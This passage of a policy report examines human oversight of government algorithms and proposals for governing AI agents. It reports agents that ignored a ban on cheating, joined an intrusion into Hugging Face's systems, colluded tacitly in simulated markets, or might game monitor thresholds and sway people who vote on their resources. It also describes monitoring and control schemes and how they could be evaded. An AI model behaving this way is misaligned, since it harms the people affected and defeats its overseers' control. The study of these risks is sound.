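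For these systems, agencies must train staff, make it possible for people to intervene, offer appeals or other remedies, and pause or stop any use that does not comply, according to the National Law Review. They can waive some requirements but must publish their reasons. The memo itself, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (ETO AGORA), also requires a plan for discontinuing a system that performs badly.

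Agencies are largely responsible for building these safeguards themselves. The Federation of American Scientists warns that smaller agencies may struggle to do so, including some whose tools have the greatest effect on poor people. Gaps in the federal inventory of AI uses support this concern.

### Green's review of 41 policies

All these rules rest on the assumption that people who can correct software will do so when it is wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares this assumption with research on how people use algorithms. The review covers 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on controversial risk scores used in US criminal justice and child welfare.

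| Approach | Number of documents | Main weakness, according to Green |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by software | 20 | An agency can avoid the rule by having someone approve every result |
| Emphasise that people can use their own judgement | 14 | People often reject good advice and accept bad advice |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it precisely, and the usual ways to achieve it work poorly |

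Some of the evidence comes from real decisions. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. US judges frequently overruled recommendations, based on risk scores, to release defendants before trial, which increased the number of people in jail. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

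Whether a judge is wrong to overrule a score depends partly on values, because the judge may care more about public safety than the score's designers did. The racial difference is much harder to defend. Green also cites a more encouraging case, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of an algorithm's errors. People can therefore sometimes provide the protection these policies promise, but a policy cannot assume that they will.

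Green's second argument is that human oversight can make a bad system seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it then has to be good enough to justify those sentences. The court's emphasis on discretion let it avoid deciding whether COMPAS was good enough.

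This argument is harder to test than the claim that people miss errors. Green quotes courts, agencies and suppliers that defend their systems by pointing to human review, but these quotes don't show how many systems officials would have abandoned without it.

### Who takes the blame

Human oversight can also create a "moral crumple zone", a term that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the nearest person for a system they could hardly control protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed or bought it.

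Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had adopted it despite many people's opposition.

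The investigators did have some control, and Green accepts that they could have been more careful. An official who has one minute to check each benefit claim has much less control. If the official approves a wrong refusal, the official's name is on the letter, and an inquiry may treat the mistake as individual carelessness. The manager who set the workload and the minister who approved the software may never have to explain their choices.

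### The arithmetic of review

The time available for each decision is easy to calculate:

minutes per decision = reviewers × hours each works per year × 60 ÷ decisions per year

Suppose an agency has 100 reviewers who each work 1,800 hours a year. If the agency makes a million decisions a year, the reviewers have 10.8 minutes for each one. If it makes ten million, they have about one minute. This assumes that they do nothing else, so the real figures would be lower.

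Time is only part of the problem, because three things have to happen before a reviewer corrects an error:

chance of correction = chance that someone reviews the decision × chance that the reviewer notices the error × chance that the reviewer succeeds in overruling it

The second probability applies only to errors that someone reviews, and the third only to errors that a reviewer notices. Suppose that reviewers who spend 10.8 minutes on each decision notice 40% of errors and successfully overrule 80% of those. With a million decisions, they can review everything and correct 32% of errors. With ten million, they can spend that long on only one decision in ten, so they correct 3.2%. If 2% of the ten million decisions are wrong, they correct 6,400 of the 200,000 errors.

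The agency could instead give every decision one minute. This would correct more errors only if reviewers could notice more than 4% of them that quickly. They might notice that share of missing signatures, but probably not of misjudged household incomes.

Where a law relies on people to ask for a review, the chance that one takes place may be very low. Green notes that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask, and that a correction may come after the harm is done.

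The 40% in this example is also an assumption, and there are reasons to expect a low figure for some tasks. Agencies often buy software because it makes better predictions than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction can be harder than making one.

A low rate of correction matters less when many errors have the same cause. If a fault affects 100 people and each has an independent 3.2% chance of a correction, the chance that a reviewer corrects at least one is:

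1 − (1 − 0.032)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

One discovery would be enough if the reviewer could get the faulty rule changed. But in Robodebt, hundreds of successful appeals did not change the rule. The calculation also overestimates the chance of catching faults that are hard to see, because reviewers may all miss such a fault for the same reason.

### Designing better reviews

Supporters of human oversight can reply that most agencies have never designed it properly. Green agrees that some improvement is probably possible. Each of the three chances suggests a different kind of change.

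An agency can find more errors by choosing which files to review according to risk. In the example with ten million decisions, suppose that half the errors are in the 10% of files with irregular earnings. If the 100 reviewers check only those files, they correct 32,000 errors (16% of the total) instead of 6,400 (3.2%). But they would miss any new kind of error in the remaining files, so the agency would also need to check some files at random.

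An agency could help reviewers notice errors by asking them to record their own view before they see the software's recommendation. Green cites experiments in which making a preliminary decision first improved how people worked with algorithms. The recorded views would also let auditors see how often the software changed someone's mind. Anthropic's trial suggests that the effect of this step may be limited, because many analysts who had already taken a side switched when the agent disagreed. Officials also need time to study the file themselves first, so an official with one minute per claim could not do this properly.

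Other common measures have performed worse. In the studies Green reviews, explanations did not help people make better use of algorithms, and they sometimes increased trust in advice that was wrong. Showing people how a model worked made them less able to detect its mistakes. Automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. These results are a problem for laws that rely on officials understanding the software and knowing about the bias.

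When more than one answer is defensible, software could present the best case for each option instead of recommending one. Anthropic's researchers suggested this after their trial but did not test it. The approach may work well for choices such as how to average a claimant's earnings, but two well-written arguments could make a weak option look as reasonable as a strong one.

Agencies can plant errors to measure what share reviewers notice. Airport security already uses this method, adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. If a benefits office plants 200 errors and its reviewers find 80, they notice about 40%, with a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the office must remove them before it sends any letters. This method cannot show whether officials adopt the software's preferences on questions with no single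 right answer, so the office would still have to measure separately how often officials follow the software.

Reviewers also need to be able to act on what they notice. Some agencies require officials to give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval before overruling software. Green suggests that researchers evaluate this practice. It might prevent careless or prejudiced decisions, but it also makes agreeing with the software the easiest choice. An agency could reduce this problem by also requiring reasons for a sample of the decisions in which officials agreed with the software.

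### Justifying a system before using it

Even a perfect reviewer cannot make an unsuitable system suitable. Green therefore proposes that agencies justify a system publicly before they adopt it. Some uses would be banned altogether. For the rest, the role of the software would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision requires human judgement:

| | Little judgement needed | Much judgement needed |
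|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy software** | Mostly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy software** | Mostly or only software | Mostly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit |

On this view, adding a person does not always improve decisions. For example, if software reliably calculates a fixed allowance, officials who adjust the result may make it worse.

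Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and software to work together would first have to show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing it on members of the public, then on the officials who would use it, and monitoring it after adoption. The agency would have to get its report approved by an elected body or through a public consultation. One model is a 2018 law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

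Requiring agencies to test a system and justify it publicly before adopting it would make the people who choose the system answer for it, which is the best response to the moral crumple zone. It would also have forced the Australian department to explain income averaging in public before it sent out any debt notices. But an agency that wants a system has an incentive to design an easy test. Green found no existing policy that required such tests before adoption, so there is no record of how well they would work. Public consultation has also become less reliable now that people can use AI to produce technical comments with almost no effort.

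### One decision or many systems

Most of these duties concern one decision, one system or one organisation. They are less useful when a benefits office, landlords and banks respond to one another's software.

| Duty | What it covers | What it could reveal about many systems |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A decision about one person | One organisation's heavy reliance on another's score |
| AI Act Article 14 | One high-risk system | Very little |
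| US rules on intervention and appeals | One system and the decisions it informs | Very little, unless someone compares the appeals |
| US inventory of AI uses | The uses that agencies report each year | Some shared suppliers, but not how systems affect one another |
| Green's review before adoption | One proposed system | Effects on other organisations, if reviewers ask about them |

The SCHUFA ruling comes closest to addressing how institutions interact, because it connects a score to what another organisation does with it. But it applies only when that organisation relies strongly on the score. If the benefits office, landlords and banks each gave only moderate weight to another's output, a person's chances could still fall slightly at every step until all three turned them down.

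The AI Act also leaves gaps in this example. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that assesses eligibility for benefits or creditworthiness, but not tenant screening. The Official Journal of the European Union sets out the EU AI Office's powers to inspect companies, demand access to their systems and impose fines. But for most systems built on general-purpose models, the office has these powers only when the same company or group of companies developed both the model and the system.

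The Act separately requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks from those models. These duties could help with algorithmic monoculture, but they are less suited to a loop between rival companies' models, because each company can assess its own model without seeing how the other models respond.

National bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can also request the documents that authorities hold about AI systems under the Act. A regulator could use this power to compare the benefits office's software with the banks' and look for signs of a loop. But it has no specific duty to do so, and it would need another way to examine the landlords' software.

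## Proposals for institutions that keep people answerable

Researchers have proposed filling the gaps in existing oversight duties by tracing agents to the people behind them, enforcing rules on groups of agents, and dividing power over AI among several bodies. Most proposals exist only on paper, although one has been tested in some detail in simulated markets.

### Tracing an agent to a person

When an AI agent wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant needs to know who can correct the decision. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes several tools for this. An agent ID would hold information about one running copy of an agent, and certification would give some assurance about how that copy behaves. Identity binding would confirm the identity of a person or organisation that the law already recognises, then link it to the agent or its actions.

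A phone service could tag an AI agent's internet calls with the identity of the person controlling the agent, which would help the police trace a scam. The person's identity would not have to be public. The tag could also be useful when the person is only partly responsible for what the agent did, because investigators would at least know where to start.

Törnberg argues that operators should keep records of what their agents do and which model each one uses, because knowing who runs an agent is of limited use without a record of what happened. Törnberg reports that about 1,200 agents in the OpenAI tests that went wrong in July 2026 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was clear which company ran the agents, but an investigator would have needed the messages to learn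 how the plan spread.

Responsibility is harder to trace when several organisations are involved. A benefits office might hire a contractor whose agent passes part of the work to another company's agent. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no technical standard covers this kind of delegation from beginning to end, and no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act, for instance, classifies systems by risk but does not settle who is responsible when an agent goes beyond its instructions.

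Engineers can probably build the tools needed to trace an AI system's decisions to a person. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) presents a working prototype in which operators prove who they are with a biometric check, and cryptographic proofs show which program ran. The program's code serves as its identity, so nobody could secretly swap in different code. The prototype shows that such a system is feasible, but it doesn't show that the system would help people who are harmed. Tracing a decision to someone helps only if another body can make that person answer for it. In Robodebt, people knew which department had sent the letters, and the scheme still lasted more than four years.

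### Agents that refuse illegal orders

In a 2025 law review article, Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors proposed that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would benefit the people the agents work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the law on people who act for others, such as employees and brokers. A broker who commits fraud on a client's orders is still answerable for it, which makes it harder for clients to profit by getting someone else to do the harm.

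Soldiers and police can refuse an order, a restraint that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing. Machines that obeyed every command would remove it, but law-following agents could preserve part of it by refusing illegal commands.

But people often disagree about what the law requires. In 2017, for example, an Australian tribunal member and the Ombudsman reached opposite conclusions about whether Robodebt was lawful. An agent that followed the Ombudsman would have kept sending debt notices, while one that followed the tribunal member would have stopped. Developers would need to decide what an agent does in such a dispute. They might have it pause and refer the question to a court. Whoever made that choice would have considerable power over the agency.

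Some harmful behaviour is legal. Software that keeps petrol prices high without an agreement between sellers usually breaks no competition law, so a law-following agent could do the same.

A written instruction to obey the law would not be enough either, because agents can ignore an explicit ban. Most did so in Vaid's experiment after seeing a teammate cheat successfully. Training may help, but a regulator could not assume that every company had trained its agents well.

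### How a governance graph works

Another approach is to remove agents' incentive to break the rules, however they were trained. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that training alone cannot guarantee good behaviour. An agent may behave well in tests and pursue a different goal later, and agents that each behave well alone may collude when they interact. *Institutional AI* proposes a governance graph, which is a public, machine-readable set of states, permitted moves and sanctions. Software outside the agents enforces it.

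In a market, it could work like this:

1. A regulator publishes the graph before trading begins.
2. In each round, a monitoring program checks public data, such as each firm's output, for signs of collusion.
3. If the signs are strong enough, the program opens a case.
4. A second program checks whether the graph allows a penalty in that case and, if so, applies it.
5. The second program records the evidence and the penalty in a permanent log.
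6. Each agent receives a notice with its current status and advice on how to recover.

An agent starts in good standing and can then receive a warning, a fine and finally a suspension. It can return to good standing when a penalty expires or after behaving well for long enough.

The graph does not depend on agents caring about the rules. A firm that wants only profit should stop colluding if:

chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty ≥ extra profit from collusion

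Suppose collusion would earn a firm an extra $300 and the monitor has a 50% chance of triggering a penalty. The penalty would then have to cost the firm at least $600. Better monitoring would allow smaller fines.

### The test in simulated markets

A companion paper, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), tested a governance graph in a market with two firms and two products. An AI agent ran each firm and decided how much of each product to make. The price fell as the firms' total output rose. The agents could not talk to each other, but earlier research had found that language models in this situation often divide the market so that each firm dominates one product.

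The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rules and tried to maximise profit. In the second, their instructions banned collusion and warned that someone might be monitoring them, but nothing happened if they broke the ban. In the third, a governance graph applied, with fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round and suspensions that stopped a firm from producing anything for several rounds.

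Each condition had 90 runs, divided equally among six pairings of three models: GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three pairings both firms used the same model, and in the other three they used different ones.

To measure collusion, the researchers calculated how concentrated the production of each product was, using the sum of the firms' squared shares. This is the same calculation as H, the measure of how many offices share a model. If one firm makes 80 units of a product and the other makes 5, the result is about 0.89, compared with 0.5 for an equal split. The researchers also measured how unevenly each firm divided its output between the two products. They then compared both figures with what competing firms would do:

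excess = (observed value − competitive value) ÷ competitive value

These figures determined each run's score, from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). For example, a run counted as severe if concentration was more than 80% above the competitive level.

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
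| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The graph reduced the average score in all six pairings. The written ban made little difference overall, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the score was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). The threat of penalties was rarely enough by itself. The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

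This is good evidence that penalties can change how agents behave when a written rule does not, but weaker evidence that customers would benefit. The monitor looked for some of the same signs the researchers used to score collusion, so agents could have avoided those signs while keeping prices high. Average profits fell by 16%, but fines account for part of the fall.

The notices also make it hard to tell why the graph worked. Agents under the graph received regular updates on their status and advice to make both products, while agents under the written ban read the same text every time. Adding a condition with the notices but no fines would show how much the fines mattered.

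Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their market left out contracts and new competitors, and that agents might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds. They also tuned the fines in earlier trials of the same market, so a different market might need different settings.

Before a government could use a graph for petrol stations, a legislature would have to give a regulator the power to fine companies for tacit collusion. It would be even harder to use one for the loop between a benefits office, landlords and banks, because the monitor would need data from all three, and there is no economic model for calculating how many claimants a fair system would refuse.

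Agents already operate in places with few such rules. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, looked for 64 institutional functions in the online network around OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents, and found at most 19% of them. The list comes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of what every society needs, so the percentage means little to anyone who doubts that theory. Ruan also found that the agents had plenty of technical infrastructure but almost no active governance, and this finding depends less on the theory.

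### Törnberg's seven principles

Penalties can discourage bad behaviour, but a group of agents also has to do useful work. Törnberg proposes seven principles for the institutions that agents work in:

- Those who benefit from shared resources should contribute to them.
- Authority should be accountable and open to challenge.
- Functions that need different standards of judgement should be separate.
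- Judgements should be diverse and independent.
- Institutions should reward criticism and correct errors.
- People should set the goals and limits, and agents should have freedom within them.
- Institutions should test and revise their rules.

Törnberg applies these principles to scientific publishing, where agents can write papers much faster than anyone can check them. Under the principle of shared contributions, operators would earn credits when their agents reviewed other papers and spend credits to submit their own. Someone who submitted a hundred papers would need their agents to do a lot of reviewing. Operators might respond with quick, superficial reviews, so Törnberg suggests that the reviews should be reviewed too.

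One way to keep an agent accountable is to let it act as an editor only while it has a good record. It would have to give reasons for its decisions, and authors could appeal to an independent reviewer. A benefits office could similarly withdraw an agent's power to refuse claims if appeal panels overturned too many of its refusals. But an agent could keep a good record simply because few claimants appealed, so the office would also need to check some refusals at random.

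The principle of independence is meant to counter algorithmic monoculture. If ten copies of one model approve a paper, their agreement is little better than one opinion. Törnberg would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and record each reviewer's opinion before that reviewer sees the others' opinions. This would help less than it might seem if rival models make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found they often do.

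Törnberg proposes experiments to test whether principles based on human institutions work for agents. Researchers would give different rules to populations of agents with the same models, tasks and resources, which is a cleaner comparison than anyone could run on human societies. For instance, they could make reviewing papers before publication mandatory in one population and voluntary in another, then count how many planted errors each population caught.

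The researchers would have to check separately whether each group kept to the goals and limits humans had set, because a rule that produced more discoveries could also encourage unauthorised coordination. Even a perfect experiment could not show whether those goals were legitimate.

These experiments are still proposals, but Törnberg has set up MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that applies some of the principles and publishes a log of its decisions. Because Törnberg also runs the journal, which the paper declares as a competing interest, independent researchers should evaluate it.

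### AI as a fourth power in society

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose treating some AI systems as a fourth societal actor, starting with a practical test for which systems qualify. A system counts if people and organisations have to adjust to what it does, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass it. A spellchecker would fail this test, while software that decides who gets a loan might pass.

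Their model is the US Constitution, particularly James Madison's idea that a political system should divide power so that no part can dominate. Some of the checks they propose would be local. A community could veto an AI system after an assessment of its effects, people could override it in high-stakes cases, and its authority to make decisions would expire unless someone renewed it.

Other proposed checks would be centralised. An independent body could demand evidence and impose sanctions, and the law would ban AI from deciding matters such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. Organisations that deploy AI would have a legal duty to act in the interests of the people their systems affect.

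A British case shows how an expiry date might help. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues report that the Department for Work and Pensions used software that wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud, and paused parts of it only after public criticism. If the software's authorization had expired after a year, the department would have had to defend the software's error rate even without that criticism. This would work only if those deciding on renewal had the error figures and were willing to refuse.

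The oversight body could be especially useful for the loop between the benefits office, landlords and banks, because it could demand records from all three. But the researchers do not count a market as an actor, since it has no central point that makes decisions, and neither does the loop. Their test could identify each of the three systems and still miss the pattern they create together, so the law would have to explicitly require the oversight body to look for such patterns.

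The comparison with a constitution also has a weakness. Courts and parliaments have powers worth protecting from one another, but the researchers' examples of AI checking other actors include price manipulation and misinformation, which are closer to abuses. People clearly should be able to check AI, but it is much less clear why anyone should protect AI's ability to check people.

### Many centres of authority

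Almeida and colleagues prefer a "polycentric" system, in which many bodies have independent authority. People would set and record each agent's goals, so that someone could later trace a decision to the person who asked for it. People would also lead the audits. Local organisations would try out AI in "sandboxes", controlled trials with close supervision.

One example is GovAI, an Australian platform on which public servants develop and test AI tools. Front-line staff noticed Robodebt's errors, so involving them could have real value. But the example shows only that a government can set up such a platform, not that it leads to fairer decisions.

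Local control also has limits. A hundred towns could each test a system carefully and all choose the same model, and no town would see the national pattern. A polycentric system would therefore still need a body to compare results across towns, much like the one Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose.

### Votes on an agent's computing power

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, suggest a more direct form of control, in which the people an agent affects decide how much computing power it gets. In each period, they can spend credits to support the agent or to oppose it. A formula then combines the contributions on each side:

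support = (√first contribution + √second contribution + …)²

Suppose five people each spend 4 credits to support an agent, and one person spends 36 to oppose it. The supporters' score is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100, while the opponent's is 36. The agent can run even though the opponent spent more than the supporters combined, because the formula favours a broad group over one person with a lot of credits.

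The agent would also need a minimum level of support and a large enough lead over its opponents. A larger lead would give it more computing power, up to a safety limit that voters could not raise. The chip itself could enforce the decision by stopping when the agent had used up its allotted computing power.

The formula works only if each person has one account. If the opponent divided the 36 credits among nine fake accounts, the opposing score would rise from 36 to 324. Chandra and colleagues assume that another system prevents this.

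A decision with broad support can also be unfair. Five people who each save a few minutes could outvote one who loses a home. Chandra and colleagues limit their proposal to agents, such as software that manages a city's electricity, whose harm people can reverse and whose effects fall on an identifiable group. They consider the proposal moderately suited to public services such as benefits and unsuited to weapons.

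They do not expect a company to hand this power to outsiders voluntarily. A regulator could require it, or a cooperative could adopt it because its members are also the agent's customers. They also propose limited liability as an incentive for companies.

The biggest unsolved problem is that an agent could influence the people who vote on it. Experiments have shown that AI advisers can shift people's choices while still seeming helpful, so an agent might gain computing power by being persuasive instead of useful. The mathematical proofs in *Resourced Authority* show how the vote would work given people's preferences, but not how to protect those preferences from the agent.

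### Who would act

| Proposal | Who would act | What they could do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers and records | Operators, with regulators or courts able to demand the records | Trace an action to a legal person | A working prototype |
| Law-following agents | Developers, perhaps under a legal requirement | Build agents that refuse illegal orders | A legal argument based on the duties of human agents |
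| Governance graph | A regulator or market operator, through software | Warn, fine and suspend firms | 90 runs of a simulated market |
| Törnberg's principles | The people who run a platform for agents | Control access, assign authority and hear appeals | One journal, with experiments proposed |
| AI as a fourth actor | Communities, legislatures and an oversight body | Veto systems, demand evidence and ban some uses | Arguments from history and past failures |
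| Polycentric governance | Local organisations and human auditors | Test, supervise and audit agents | One example from Australia |
| Votes on computing power | Verified people whom the agent affects | Raise, cut or stop an agent's resources | Mathematical proofs |

### Whether software should oversee software

Several of these proposals rely on software to control other software. Almeida and colleagues warn that each new layer of automated control leaves less room for people to act. If a benefits office used a second AI system to check the first, officials would have to trust the second, and someone would then need to check it too.

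In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), all affiliated with Google, think governments will need AI to audit other AI systems, though they accept that the auditors need auditing too. Without it, they argue, a financial regulator would be trying to catch sophisticated trading software with spreadsheets. They imagine a labour department's AI system auditing a company's hiring software, while a system run by the courts checks the government's own software. People would remain involved, and no system would regulate itself.

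People probably cannot inspect every trade. But the company, the labour department and the courts would need systems that make different mistakes, or all three could miss the same kind of discrimination.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use a monitor with fixed numerical thresholds instead of a language model, and anyone can read its rules and its log of penalties. A regulator could review that one set of rules instead of thousands of decisions. This works best when violations show up in simple figures, such as market shares. It is harder to set a threshold for whether an official treated a claimant fairly.

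Simple rules also do not correct themselves, as Robodebt's averaging formula showed. A governance graph would need someone outside the agency who could suspend a bad rule, and the people harmed by the rule would need a way to reach that person.

### Whether calling AI an actor protects its makers

Describing an AI system as an actor could make it easier for a company to blame the system for a harmful decision. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues reply that their claim is "functional, not ontological". They mean that some AI systems play the role of an actor in institutions, not that the systems have minds or deserve legal rights. People treat companies and states as actors in the same way, without thinking they are conscious.

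The comparison with companies also shows why the objection is serious. A company's legal status usually protects shareholders from its debts, but the company itself can own property and pay damages. An AI system has no money of its own, so treating it as the responsible party could leave victims with nothing. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues mention possible solutions, including strict liability, which would make the organisation using the system pay even if it had not been careless, but they leave the choice to future work. A legislature would need to make that choice before adopting their framework.

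The objection applies even more strongly to the votes on computing power. Under that proposal, a company that kept its agent within the approved limits would owe no more than a deposit it had paid in advance. If the agent caused harm beyond that amount, the victims would bear the rest. In the formal model, only people who had spent credits opposing the agent receive compensation, so a claimant who had never heard of the vote would get nothing. Chandra and colleagues argue that the cap would encourage companies to accept public control, but a government could make that control compulsory and leave liability uncapped.

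### When operators can copy their agents

Human institutions often rely on people having one identity and one reputation. A dishonest accountant who loses a licence may never work in the profession again, but an operator who loses an AI agent can start an identical one within minutes. Evans and colleagues note that agents can already create copies of themselves.

Törnberg proposes attaching obligations and penalties to the operator. The market test similarly penalized the firm: fines reduced its profit and a suspension stopped its production. Replacing the agent would not have removed either penalty. The proposal is convincing as long as the operator is easy to identify and has something to lose. Someone who could register a new company every week could escape a bad reputation almost as easily as an agent could, so regulators would also need to know who owned each company.

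*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action may be harmless when one person does it but harmful when AI systems do it at great speed or scale. For example, a flood of AI-written appeals could overwhelm a benefits office even though each appeal is lawful. Penalties for individual operators would not solve this if each operator had sent only one appeal.

Many laws also depend on what someone intended. Fraud, for example, usually requires an intention to deceive. If an agent understates a claimant's income because it misread a payslip, the claimant may never have seen the error and the agent's developer may never have heard of the claimant. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* suggests that such cases may require changes to the law as well as better technology. One option would be for courts to ask whether the operator took reasonable care to prevent the error,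 which they could judge without deciding what the agent intended.
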